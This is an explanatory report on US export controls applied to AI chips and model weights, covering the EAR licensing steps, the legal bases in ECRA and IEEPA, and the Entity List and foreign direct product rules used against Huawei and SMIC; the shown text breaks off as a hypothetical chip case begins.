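# US export controls on AI chips and model weights, and their legal basis in ECRA and IEEPA

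## How US export controls work

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners without the government's permission. The United States has had a comprehensive system of peacetime export controls since 1949. In October 2022 it began applying that system to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep them from China, and it has twice applied it to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. The EAR's legal authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), an emergency-powers statute, as a backup.

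### One sale, question by question

Suppose a California company sells AI chips to a data center in Malaysia and ships them from a US warehouse. Before shipping, the company must work out for itself whether it needs a license. BIS's *Part 732*, the chapter of the EAR that guides exporters through the rules, lists five facts that determine the answer: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

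The first question is jurisdiction, meaning whether the chips are "subject to the EAR." Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it now is. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts (generally 25 percent of the value, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted countries). The foreign direct product rule adds certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The California chips are subject to the EAR because they are in a US warehouse. This does not yet mean that anyone needs a license, since even ordinary goods such as US-made office chairs are subject to the EAR.

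AI chips are on Commerce's control list, but some goods fall outside the EAR because another agency has exclusive control of them. The State Department licenses weapons and other items on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department handle nuclear equipment and technology. The Treasury Department administers sanctions. Export controls mostly apply to particular items, whereas sanctions cut a country, company or person off from many kinds of dealings, including payments. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, point out that Commerce also licenses some defense articles, and a single sale may have to satisfy more than one agency.

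The company next looks for its chip on that list, the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Servers built around such chips fall under 4A090, in the category for computers. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the list are classified as EAR99. An exporter may ask BIS to classify an item and should get an answer within 14 days, but an exporter who classifies an item wrongly is still liable. Fergusson and colleagues give the civil penalty as $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large order of AI chips, twice the value is far more than $300,000.

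The exporter then checks the destination. For most goods this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, in which an X means the sale needs a license. For AI chips the rules refer instead to country groups. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain close partners of the United States; D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national-security and missile concerns; D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules almost always name Macau alongside D:5. AI chips need a license for D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some partners. Malaysia is in none of these groups, and until November 2026 the company could in practice have shipped to most Malaysian buyers without a license. That month BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,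 on the ground that chips sent there have a higher than normal risk of diversion to forbidden buyers.

Whether a sale needs a license can also depend on the buyer. If a US-headquartered company owns the data center, the new requirement for Malaysia does not apply, provided that the seller files certain reports. If the owner's ultimate parent is Chinese, the sale needs a license even in a country where other buyers need none. Holland & Knight (2026) traces this rule to 2023. The seller must also check the buyer against lists of names, most importantly the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organizations that may not receive specified items without a license.

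How an item will be used matters separately. Under the November 2026 rule, the sale needs a license, wherever the data center is, if the seller knows that the center will supply large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. An older control, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, applies a similar knowledge-based test to items bound for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to look. A seller deceived by a buyer may still fall outside the standard, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the knowledge standard among the limits on the controls. The last of the five facts, what else the parties do, mostly matters for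 people who finance, broker or forward goods for weapons programs.

If any of these tests produces a license requirement, the company can look for a license exception, a standing permission for sales that meet listed conditions. Exceptions mainly help with requirements based on the item and its destination, and seldom with those based on the end user or the end use.

An export can require a license for any one of three reasons: the item and its destination, who will receive it, or what they will use it for. A chip not powerful enough to fall under 3A090 may still need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List. An EAR99 item, which can go to most of the world without a license, may need one if it is headed for an advanced chip factory in China.

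### Exports that never cross the US border

An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, so sending a file abroad counts, as does shipping chips from California. If the Malaysian company later sends the chips on to Thailand, that is a *reexport*, a movement from one foreign country to another. If it sells them to another buyer in Kuala Lumpur, or keeps them and puts them to a different use, that is an *in-country transfer*, which the regulations define as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The EAR apply to both, so chips remain controlled after the original sale.

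When an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a *deemed export*. Showing the person plans or discussing the technology can count as a release. Sharing object code (finished program files) does not count, nor does handing someone a chip, unless inspecting the chip reveals controlled technology. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons such as refugees, or to fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Fergusson and colleagues report that BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4 percent of all applications, and that about 44 percent of the deemed-export applications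 concerned Chinese nationals.

None of these definitions fits *remote access* well, because a customer in Shanghai who rents time on the Malaysian chips over the internet receives no hardware and need not receive any controlled technology. BIS therefore applied its November 2026 control to the chips going into the data center and to later changes in how the center uses them.

### Applying for a license

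If the California company does need a license, BIS will judge its application under a *license review policy*, which the rules set separately from the requirement to apply. The policy can be a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome, a presumption of approval, which means the government needs a reason to refuse, or case-by-case review, which starts with no presumption. The supercomputer and chip-factory control, as it stood in early 2025, used all three. BIS presumed denial for D:5 countries, Macau and companies based there, and presumed approval for companies from the United States and close partners. It reviewed most other applications case by case, including those for some less powerful AI chips.

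Changing the review policy can therefore change a seller's chances of getting a license, even when the license requirement stays the same. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for exports to China and Macau by moving chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

According to BIS's *Part 750*, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application to BIS. The text still lists a fourth reviewer, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999. BIS has nine days to check an application and refer it to the other agencies, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must cite its legal basis, and one that does not respond counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case moves to successively higher levels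 of review.

| Level | Who decides | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary selects | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries and similar officials, by majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
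| The President | The President | No deadline | None |

Together with the nine days and the 30 days, these periods add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. The wait can be much longer because the count pauses while BIS waits for more information from the applicant, US officials check on the buyer, or the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government.

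Commerce has more power in the early stages of an interagency dispute over a license than in the later ones. The Commerce official who chairs the Operating Committee can overrule the other agencies, and only an official in a Senate-confirmed post can escalate the case. On the Review Board, Commerce has one vote of four. If BIS intends to deny a license, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, as far as national security allows, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

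### Changing the rules quickly

Publishing a new rule takes time, and buyers who see one coming can stockpile. BIS has two ways around the delay.

The *is-informed letter* is the narrower tool. Many end-use controls let BIS tell a particular company that a particular export now needs a license because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a forbidden use. The requirement binds that company at once, without a published rule. An official may deliver the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. In 2025, BIS used this power to require licenses for sales to China by the makers of chip-design software. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS withdrew the requirement that July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US firms. The letters take effect quickly and are easy to reverse, but competitors that have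 not received one may not know what the requirement is.

An *interim final rule* applies to everyone and takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, which it collects afterwards and may use to revise the text. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on November 16 and it took effect just three days later, with comments open until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The formal division of labor among agencies also matters less in rulemaking than in licensing. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, had written the rule and directed its issue, although neither is a standing reviewer of license applications.

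### Why chips and model weights

Building an advanced AI model takes computing power, data, research ideas and skilled people. Most of these are hard to stop at a border. Researchers publish many of their ideas, and the EAR do not cover published information or fundamental research.

Chips are easier to control than model weights. They are physical objects, and a serious AI data center needs thousands of them, along with a great deal of electricity and cooling. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the most capable chips, and even fewer can manufacture them, with TSMC in Taiwan far ahead. A government that can direct those companies controls most of the supply without monitoring every user. People can still smuggle chips or rent them remotely, but smugglers have to physically transport every chip.

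*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training a model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but its weights are a file that can be copied perfectly for almost nothing, and inspectors cannot retrieve a copy once it has left the country. A control on weights therefore has to work before the first unauthorized copy is made. It also does little to restrict a model whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, because the EAR do not cover published software and information.

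In January 2025, BIS created an ECCN for model weights, 4E091, that covered only unpublished weights of the most advanced models. BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Unpublished weights on a US company's servers remain subject to the EAR, like other items in the United States, and a license requirement based on the end user or end use can still apply to them.

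## The two statutes: emergency powers and the Export Control Reform Act

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated the power to control exports to the executive branch. Until 2018 it did so only for limited periods. When a period ran out, Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, and from 1994 to 2018 the EAR rested almost entirely on such declarations.

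### From temporary statutes to a standing emergency

Congress authorized the first modern export controls in 1940, on military equipment, and extended them to civilian goods during the Second World War. It kept them after the war because foreign demand for American goods was so strong that unrestricted exports would have pushed up prices at home. The Cold War gave Congress a different reason for controls, and the Export Control Act of 1949 allowed them to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy or guard national security. The act was due to expire in 1951, but Congress renewed it, largely unchanged, for almost twenty years.

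Fergusson and colleagues describe the 1949 regime as close to an embargo. It was also stricter than the controls on the Soviet bloc that the United States and its European allies had agreed through a committee called CoCom. By the late 1960s, American companies were complaining that they were losing business to European and Japanese competitors who could sell the same goods. Congress responded with the Export Administration Act of 1969, which required the government to report its reasons for restricting goods that buyers could get elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979 loosened the system further, and today's EAR descend from it.

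These statutes all had expiry dates, and from the 1970s Congress often failed to renew them in time. When the 1969 act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. A year later Congress removed that act's peacetime emergency powers and passed IEEPA to replace them. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* describes this change as one of Congress's efforts to limit what Presidents could do by declaring emergencies. Presidents still invoked IEEPA, as Ford had the older law, to keep export controls in force each time the 1979 act lapsed. After 1994 Congress revived that act only once, for ten months ending in August 2001.

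That month Bush (2001), in *Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, declared the emergency that would serve as the legal basis for the EAR for the next 17 years. He identified the threat as "the unrestricted access of foreign parties to U.S. goods and technology" in light of the 1979 act's expiration, along with certain foreign boycotts. Presidents renewed the declaration every August. In *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, the White House (2017) still gave as the reason that Congress had not renewed the act.

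### What IEEPA allows

Lawyers cite provisions of both statutes by their section number in either the original act or Title 50 of the US Code. For example, section 203 of IEEPA is 50 U.S.C. 1702, and section 1758 of ECRA is 50 U.S.C. 4817. The citations below use the Code numbers.

Under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), the President may act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States," and the President must declare a national emergency over it. The powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose," and a new threat requires a new declaration. The statute does not define "unusual" or "extraordinary," and the 2001 order shows how little could satisfy the test in practice, although it is demanding on paper.

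Section 1702(a)(1)(B) gives the President very broad power to "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" many kinds of dealings in property, including its acquisition, use, transfer, importation and exportation. A foreign country or foreign national must have some interest in the property, and either the property or the person dealing in it must be subject to US jurisdiction. A Malaysian company's contract to buy chips from a California warehouse would ordinarily meet both conditions. In 2026, however, the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs.

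IEEPA requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using its powers, report to Congress immediately after using them, and report again at least every six months. Under the National Emergencies Act, each emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the President publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress. Automatic termination is a weaker check than it appears, because in practice a renewal takes one page and Congress does not have to vote on it.

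The civil penalty for violating IEEPA is the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, before adjustment for inflation. Willful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The government has ten years to bring a case. IEEPA also protects people who obey it, so a company that breaks a contract because an order under the act forbids delivery has a defense if the customer sues.

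### The exemption for information

IEEPA has four exemptions. The President may not use it to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, or trade in information. The information exemption, in section 1702(b)(3), is called the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman of California. Of the four, it matters most for AI because software and model weights are information in the everyday sense.

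Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988. The original version protected imports and exports of "publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche, tapes, or other informational materials." In 1994 Congress widened it to cover "any information or informational materials," whatever the "format or medium of transmission," and added compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the open-ended list of examples. The exemption applies to both commercial trade and gifts.

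Both versions excluded certain exports from protection. The current text does not protect material "otherwise controlled for export under section 5" of the 1979 act, which dealt with national security, or material controlled under section 6, which dealt with foreign policy, if the section 6 control serves nonproliferation or antiterrorism. It also does not protect material covered by the espionage laws. Without these exceptions, someone could have freely exported missile designs by calling them publications.

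ECRA complicated this arrangement in 2018 by repealing sections 5 and 6 without updating the Berman Amendment. A developer challenging a control on model weights could therefore argue that the weights are "information" in digital form and that the exceptions refer to controls that no longer exist. The government could answer that Congress meant to continue the old national-security controls, and that weights work more like a machine part than a book or a news feed.

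The developer could not avoid or win this dispute merely by pointing out that BIS now acts under ECRA instead of IEEPA. Under section 4813(b), BIS may not use ECRA to control any item that IEEPA's exemptions protect, except some donations for which the President has made a special finding. Section 4817(b)(4) repeats the limit for emerging technologies. Fergusson and colleagues think Congress probably carried the exemptions over because the export control system had relied on IEEPA for so long.

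But the broadest reading of the exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of ECRA. The act authorizes controls on "technology," which it defines as including "information, in tangible or intangible form," needed to develop, produce or use an item. If every kind of information were exempt, that authority would cover almost nothing. A court would have to distinguish exempt information, such as a newspaper, from information that can be controlled, such as a chip design, and neither statute contains a test for this.

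### Why Congress wanted a permanent law

Running export controls through IEEPA worked, but the act was poorly suited to the purpose. It has no provisions on control lists, license application procedures or which departments should review applications, and it gives export-control agents no powers of arrest. All of that came from the lapsed 1979 act and from executive orders, and the whole system depended on the President renewing a declared emergency each summer.

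By 2018 members of Congress also worried that Chinese companies could obtain sensitive technology by buying into American firms or forming joint ventures with them. Congress wrote ECRA together with a reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Edward Royce, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill would close gaps that could let "artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" reach "potential adversaries such as Beijing." Section 4812(c) therefore requires the President to apply controls whatever form the deal takes, including joint ventures.

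ECRA became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It has no expiry date. The existing EAR, licenses and orders stayed in force until changed.

### ECRA's policy and powers

Section 4811 is a statement of policy with competing aims. It says the government should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" to serve security or foreign policy. Its aims include preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States and maintaining American leadership in science and manufacturing, which "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets." The statute, as reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Export Control Reform* (2019), also clearly favors acting with allies. It states that controls shared by several countries "are most effective" and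 that one country's controls on goods widely available elsewhere are generally less effective.

The last paragraph of the section is unusually strict. It allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the preceding ten paragraphs. Taken literally, this would call into question both a chip control that helped security but made American chipmakers less competitive and a decision to allow sales that helped the chipmakers but weakened security somewhat. It is hard to imagine a significant chip rule that advances every objective at once, so the paragraph probably works more as an instruction to weigh them all.

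Under section 4812, ECRA's main grant of power, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons." An item is a commodity, software or technology. The power requires neither an emergency nor a foreign interest in the property.

Section 4813 then assigns the work to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and other departments. Its provisions are the statutory basis for most of the tools that BIS uses:

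- a list of controlled items, which is the Commerce Control List;
- a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, which supports the Entity List;
- licenses, with conditions, and exceptions to the need for them;
- notices to particular people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, the basis of is-informed letters;
- "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it.

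The section also requires a process for judging whether a foreign product is good and plentiful enough to make a US control ineffective. That concern dates back to 1969 and is relevant to Chinese-made AI chips.

### Controls on people

ECRA covers certain activities of "United States persons, wherever located," even when no American goods or technology are involved. The term includes citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States. Under the law as Congress passed it in 2018, these activities had to relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military intelligence services.

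The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Has New Authorities to Impose Controls over Activities of US Persons* describes how BIS broadened these controls in January 2021, from work that would "directly assist" a forbidden use to work that would "support" one. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may help such a use, as well as negotiating or arranging finance. An American engineer employed abroad can therefore need a license to do their job.

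In October 2022 BIS applied the same power to China's most advanced chip factories. It issued a regulation informing all US persons that they needed a license for activities supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China. BIS had previously sent such notices confidentially to individual companies. Advanced chips are not on the statute's list of activities, so BIS justified the rule on the grounds that they could be used in weapons of mass destruction and by military intelligence. Most chips also have ordinary uses, and the rule applied even to workers who knew of no connection to weapons.

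Congress widened the power that December through a defense bill that replaced "military intelligence services" with "military, security, or intelligence services." The sponsors were mainly concerned about surveillance. Former American intelligence officers had hacked dissidents and journalists for the United Arab Emirates, and the 2018 wording did not cover help given to a civilian spy agency or police force. The new words could also support controls on American services to Chinese state bodies that use AI for surveillance, regardless of who made the chips. The change only expanded the government's authority, and BIS still had to write rules before anyone had a new duty.

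### Licenses, penalties and procedure

Under section 4815, Commerce must decide license applications promptly, with other departments taking part. Congress expressed the view that decisions should generally take 30 days, though the formal limit in the EAR is 90. Applicants must supply information about how the export would affect the US defense industrial base. Commerce must refuse a license that would significantly harm that base, for instance by making a product scarcer for the military.

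The same section bars Commerce from charging anyone a fee for applying for a license or having the application reviewed. This rule drew little attention until 2025, when the government began approving chip sales to China in return for payment.

Section 4819 sets the same maximum criminal penalties as IEEPA and a slightly higher fixed amount for civil fines. Commerce may also revoke a violator's licenses or prohibit it from exporting controlled items, and it may bar a convicted exporter, and people or companies connected to it, for up to ten years. These restrictions can harm a business more than the fine. A bank or freight forwarder also commits a violation if it handles goods knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Anyone who has made a statement to Commerce in connection with a license must correct it when the facts change, such as when a buyer moves chips after promising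 where they would stay.

ECRA authorized BIS agents to make arrests, carry firearms, set up undercover companies, and check on goods before licensing and after delivery. Information from license applications stays confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees can obtain this information, but outsiders trying to judge whether BIS is licensing AI chips wisely mostly cannot.

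Section 4821 exempts functions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how people challenge them. This includes the requirement to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often invites comments anyway. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a November 2026 BIS rule postponing an expansion of the Entity List, cites section 4821 as the reason for skipping these steps.

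The exemption also covers the APA's provisions on court review, under which companies normally ask a judge to set aside a rule as arbitrary or badly reasoned. An exporter facing a civil penalty still has the right to a formal hearing within the agency. The President must also give two congressional committees advance notice and an explanation of proposed changes to the EAR. A company that objects to a chip rule may therefore do better to take its complaint to one of those committees than to sue.

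### Emerging and foundational technologies

Section 4817 was the part of ECRA meant for technologies like AI. It requires the relevant departments to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not covered by certain existing lists. Before identifying a technology, the government must consider how far it has developed abroad, how controls might affect its development at home, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must include public notice and comment, even though section 4821 generally exempts ECRA actions from that requirement.

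Once the government has identified a technology, Commerce must set suitable controls on it. At a minimum, it must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including arms embargoes such as the one on China. Exceptions cover some ordinary business, such as selling a finished product with the technology that customers normally receive. The State Department must propose the control to international export-control groups. If a group has not adopted it within three years, officials may decide whether security still justifies keeping it as a US-only control.

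BIS began in November 2018 by asking for comments on 14 broad categories, among them AI and machine learning, microprocessors, robotics and biotechnology. Companies urged it to keep any controls narrow. By late 2019 BIS was reportedly planning to control specific items instead of whole fields. By June 2021, according to Fergusson and colleagues, it had imposed controls on 11 items that the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, had adopted in 2018 and 2019. It had also imposed a control on chambers for growing biological agents, agreed in another international group, and a US-only control on software that automates the analysis of satellite and other geographic images. A control on software for DNA synthesizers was still a proposal. BIS had asked the public how to define "foundational" technologies but had not settled on a definition.

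That was a small result for nearly three years' work. Members of Congress complained, partly because they thought CFIUS could not screen foreign investments properly until BIS had named the technologies to protect.

The task itself caused some of the delay. "Artificial intelligence" is too vague for a control list, because an exporter must be able to tell whether a particular program is on it. Officials needed a technical threshold that would cover only the dangerous versions, in fields where researchers were changing the technology every year and much of the work was happening abroad. Several departments then had to agree. Working through international groups made the controls more effective, but their timing then depended on how quickly those groups acted.

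Sections 4812 and 4813 also let BIS add items to the control list without identifying them as emerging technologies or taking comments first. If BIS wanted to control chips quickly, it had little reason to start with section 4817.

Section 4817 lets Commerce use "interim controls," such as telling a particular person that a license is required, while it prepares a full regulation. However, this power applies to technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process, which includes public comment. As worded, the section therefore lets Commerce control a technology sooner after identifying it, but not skip the identification. This limit became important in June 2026, when the government applied section 4817 to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

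The section also gives the other departments more influence over licensing. The Commerce official who chairs the Operating Committee can normally overrule them, but section 4822 allows the committee to decide cases about emerging or foundational technology by majority vote.

### The statutes compared

| | IEEPA | ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad | None |
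| Reach | Dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction; US persons' support for certain weapons and for foreign military, security or intelligence services |
| Exempt | Personal communications, most humanitarian donations, informational materials, travel | The same, as far as they involve exported items |
| Procedure | Consultation with Congress where possible; reports at once and every six months | Advance notice to two committees; public comment required only for identifying emerging and foundational technologies |
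| Court review | No exemption from the APA for agencies that carry out the President's orders | Exempt from the APA's provisions on court review |
| Expiry | Each emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it | None |

ECRA is the stronger basis for most chip controls. It is permanent, it requires no finding of a threat, and its controls are harder to challenge under the APA. IEEPA is more useful for restricting activities that are not exports, such as remote access to chips. ECRA's main power covers items, and a remote customer does not receive any. IEEPA's power over the "use" of property and "transactions involving" it fits remote access better, provided that the President has declared an emergency that covers the problem and that either the property or someone in the transaction is under US jurisdiction.

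### What IEEPA still does

IEEPA is best known as the legal basis for Treasury sanctions, but the government has also used it to restrict investment. ECRA can stop an American firm from sending controlled technology to a Chinese company, but not from sending it money. Investors often bring contacts and management advice too. In August 2023, President Biden declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies and directed the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese work on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. President Trump extended that emergency for another year in August 2026 (White House, 2026).

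By then, Congress had passed its own law, a December 2025 statute that provides for prohibiting some foreign investments and requiring notice of others. Part of it appears in *50 U.S.C. § 4589* on the legal-research site Counsel Stack. The statute's sanctions provisions, also on Counsel Stack, still refer to IEEPA's section on penalties.

Other emergencies concern technology coming into the United States. A May 2019 order allows Commerce to block dealings in foreign information and communications technology that could endanger American networks. The White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) extended the emergency underlying that order. In August 2026, the President declared a new emergency over the electricity grid in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). According to Willrich's *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring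 a National Emergency* (2026), the energy secretary may now prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose a security risk.

The export-control emergency declared in 2001 is still in force, although the chip controls do not depend on it. ECRA repealed most of the 1979 act but kept sections 11A, 11B and 11C, which provide for sanctions on foreigners who violate multilateral export controls or help spread missiles and chemical or biological weapons. ECRA directed the President to carry out these sections under IEEPA, which requires a national emergency. Trump (2025), in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, gave this as the reason for renewal, replacing the earlier reason that Congress had not acted. The President renewed the emergency again in August 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect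 to Export Control Regulations*, 2026).

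## Listing companies and reaching foreign-made chips, 2018 to 2026

Before October 2022, when BIS began controlling AI chips by their performance, it kept advanced chips from Chinese companies mainly by naming the companies on the Entity List. The Commerce Department created the list in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation. BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed companies a formal right to ask for removal, and ECRA gave the list a permanent statutory basis in 2018.

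### Getting on the list, and off it

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the legal standard for listing a company. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The rule's examples include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing US officials who are checking where goods ended up. A company can also be listed through no fault of its own if its government keeps refusing to let those officials in. BIS may not use this rule to list US persons.

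The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Its members are Commerce (the chair), State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. Any member may propose a name, and BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a vote within 30 days unless all the members agree to wait. A majority can add a company, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. One agency can therefore block a removal in the committee, though the others can appeal to the same higher boards that settle license disputes, which decide by majority vote.

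A company that wants to come off the list writes to the committee with its reasons. BIS may remove the company if it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. The company cannot appeal a refusal through BIS's ordinary appeals process.

Once a company is listed, sellers need a license for the items its entry specifies, which are often everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods such as office chairs. The requirement applies when the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. Almost no license exceptions are available, and BIS (2025) describes the review policy as generally a presumption of denial. Americans may still buy from a company on the Entity List. Treasury sanctions are stricter and can also freeze a company's US assets.

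The Military End-User List, which BIS created in December 2020, is narrower than the Entity List. It names companies that the government has determined to be "military end users," a term that covers armed forces, national police and intelligence services as well as firms that support military uses. The same committee runs both lists under the same voting rules. According to the founding rule on govinfo, the underlying control covered only specified items going to China, Russia or Venezuela. A Chinese company on the list could still buy other items, such as an office chair, without a license. The list is deliberately incomplete, and a seller who knows that an unlisted buyer is a military end user also needs a license.

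### Huawei and SMIC

BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, in May 2019, citing mainly a US indictment that accused it of violating sanctions on Iran. The listing took effect on May 16, the day the notice went on public display, according to International Trade Insights' *Huawei Targeted by Entity List Designation and Executive Order* (2019). The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also named 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 places outside the United States, on the ground that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the listing. BIS still allowed certain dealings, such as supporting existing networks, under a temporary license that it kept extending until August 2020.

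In December 2020, BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies in China's military-industrial complex. Three months earlier, it had used is-informed letters to require some of SMIC's suppliers to get licenses. The listing covered all items subject to the EAR. BIS would presume denial for items uniquely required to make chips at the 10-nanometer generation or more advanced, and would judge everything else case by case. SMIC could therefore hope to keep buying for its older production lines, which made most of its chips.

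### Why chips still reached Huawei from Taiwan

The Huawei listing had a large gap because it applied only to items subject to the EAR, and Huawei's most important chips were not. Huawei designed them in China and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan, so they were neither in the United States nor of US origin. TSMC continued shipping them to Huawei after the listing.

The EAR's *de minimis* rule, the 25 percent test for US parts in foreign goods, did not help BIS reach foreign-made chips. The exporter divides the value of the controlled US parts, meaning those that would themselves need a license to go to the same country, by the value of the whole product. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734* gives the method. If a foreign-made server worth $200,000 is bound for China and contains $40,000 of controlled US parts, the share is 20 percent and the server is outside the EAR. With $60,000 of controlled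 parts, the share is 30 percent and the entire server is subject to the EAR. Some sensitive items, including certain chipmaking machines, have no minimum share.

This calculation suits a server, which is assembled from parts, but hardly applies to a chip. TSMC relied heavily on American machines and design software, but these do not count toward the 25 percent because they are not in the chip itself.

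An older foreign direct product rule covered products based on how they were made. It survives as the "National Security" rule in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. It applies only if both the product and the kind of US technology behind it are under national-security controls, so it did not cover an ordinary phone processor.

BIS wrote a new rule for Huawei in May 2020. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* explains that the rule had two parts. The first covered items, including chip designs, that Huawei produced or developed using certain US software or technology. The second covered items that foreign factories made with equipment derived from US technology, and was aimed at chips that TSMC and others made to Huawei's designs. By then, the Entity List included 114 Huawei affiliates, according to Baker McKenzie. Thompson Hine's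 *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign Produced Direct Products* notes that chips already in production could ship until September 14. TSMC announced in July that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since the rule took effect and did not plan to ship after September 14.

Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, even if they were made on the same machines. In August, BIS closed this route with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), under which the test no longer depended on who had designed the chips.

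### One chip through the test

In one hypothetical case, TSMC has made a Huawei-designed phone processor in Taiwan and is about to send it to a factory in China that assembles Huawei phones. The shipment raises three questions under the current rule.

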